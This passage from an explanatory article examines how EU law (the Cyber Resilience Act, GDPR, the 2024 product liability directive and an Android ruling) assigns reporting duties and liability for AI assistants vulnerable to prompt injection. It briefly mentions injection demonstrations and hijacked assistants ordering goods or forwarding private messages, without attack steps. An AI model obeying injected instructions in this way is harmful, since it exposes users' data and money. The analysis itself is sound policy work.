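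The phone maker can usually act fastest, because it can cut off an app or a model before anyone has found the cause. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Android decision lets Google temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer warns that Google judges this evidence itself and could shut out a competitor by mistake. The word "practices" also fits a dishonest provider better than an honest one whose model an attacker has manipulated, although the honest provider's assistant may need to be suspended just as quickly.

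### Duties that already apply

The Commission notes that the EU's privacy law (the GDPR) and its Cyber Resilience Act continue to apply to assistants on Android. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. It lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home as "important" products, in the same class as smart door locks. Makers of products in this class may assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards; otherwise an outside body must assess it.

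Under the Act's original timetable, most of these requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also report severe security incidents and inform affected users. The duty covers products that were already on sale.

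This duty would not have covered the demonstrations by SafeBreach, Miggo or RSAC, because it applies only when there is evidence that a malicious attacker has used the weakness. The duty also falls on the product's manufacturer, which may not be the company that can see the attack. The Act counts software on a server as part of a product if the product needs it and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed. Apple's own server models would probably qualify. ChatGPT probably would not count as part of the iPhone, though OpenAI has duties for its own app.

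From December 2027 makers face a harder problem, because the products they sell must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, in line with their assessment of the risks. Prompt injection is known and exploitable, and developers may never be able to remove it completely. Regulators could hardly ban every assistant for this, so they will have to decide how much of the weakness may remain. A maker that doesn't let the model control the door lock should find it easier to justify its product than one that promises a better filter.

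If private messages leak, the GDPR separately requires the company responsible for the data to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When a request has passed through three companies, they may first have to work out which of them is responsible.

Compensation follows other rules. An EU directive from 2024 treats software as a product and can make the maker of a faulty component liable along with the maker of the whole device. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so most phones and speakers already in homes stay under the older law. An owner can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, but she must still show that a defect caused the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. Someone whose hijacked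 assistant ordered goods or forwarded her messages would therefore need another legal basis for a claim.
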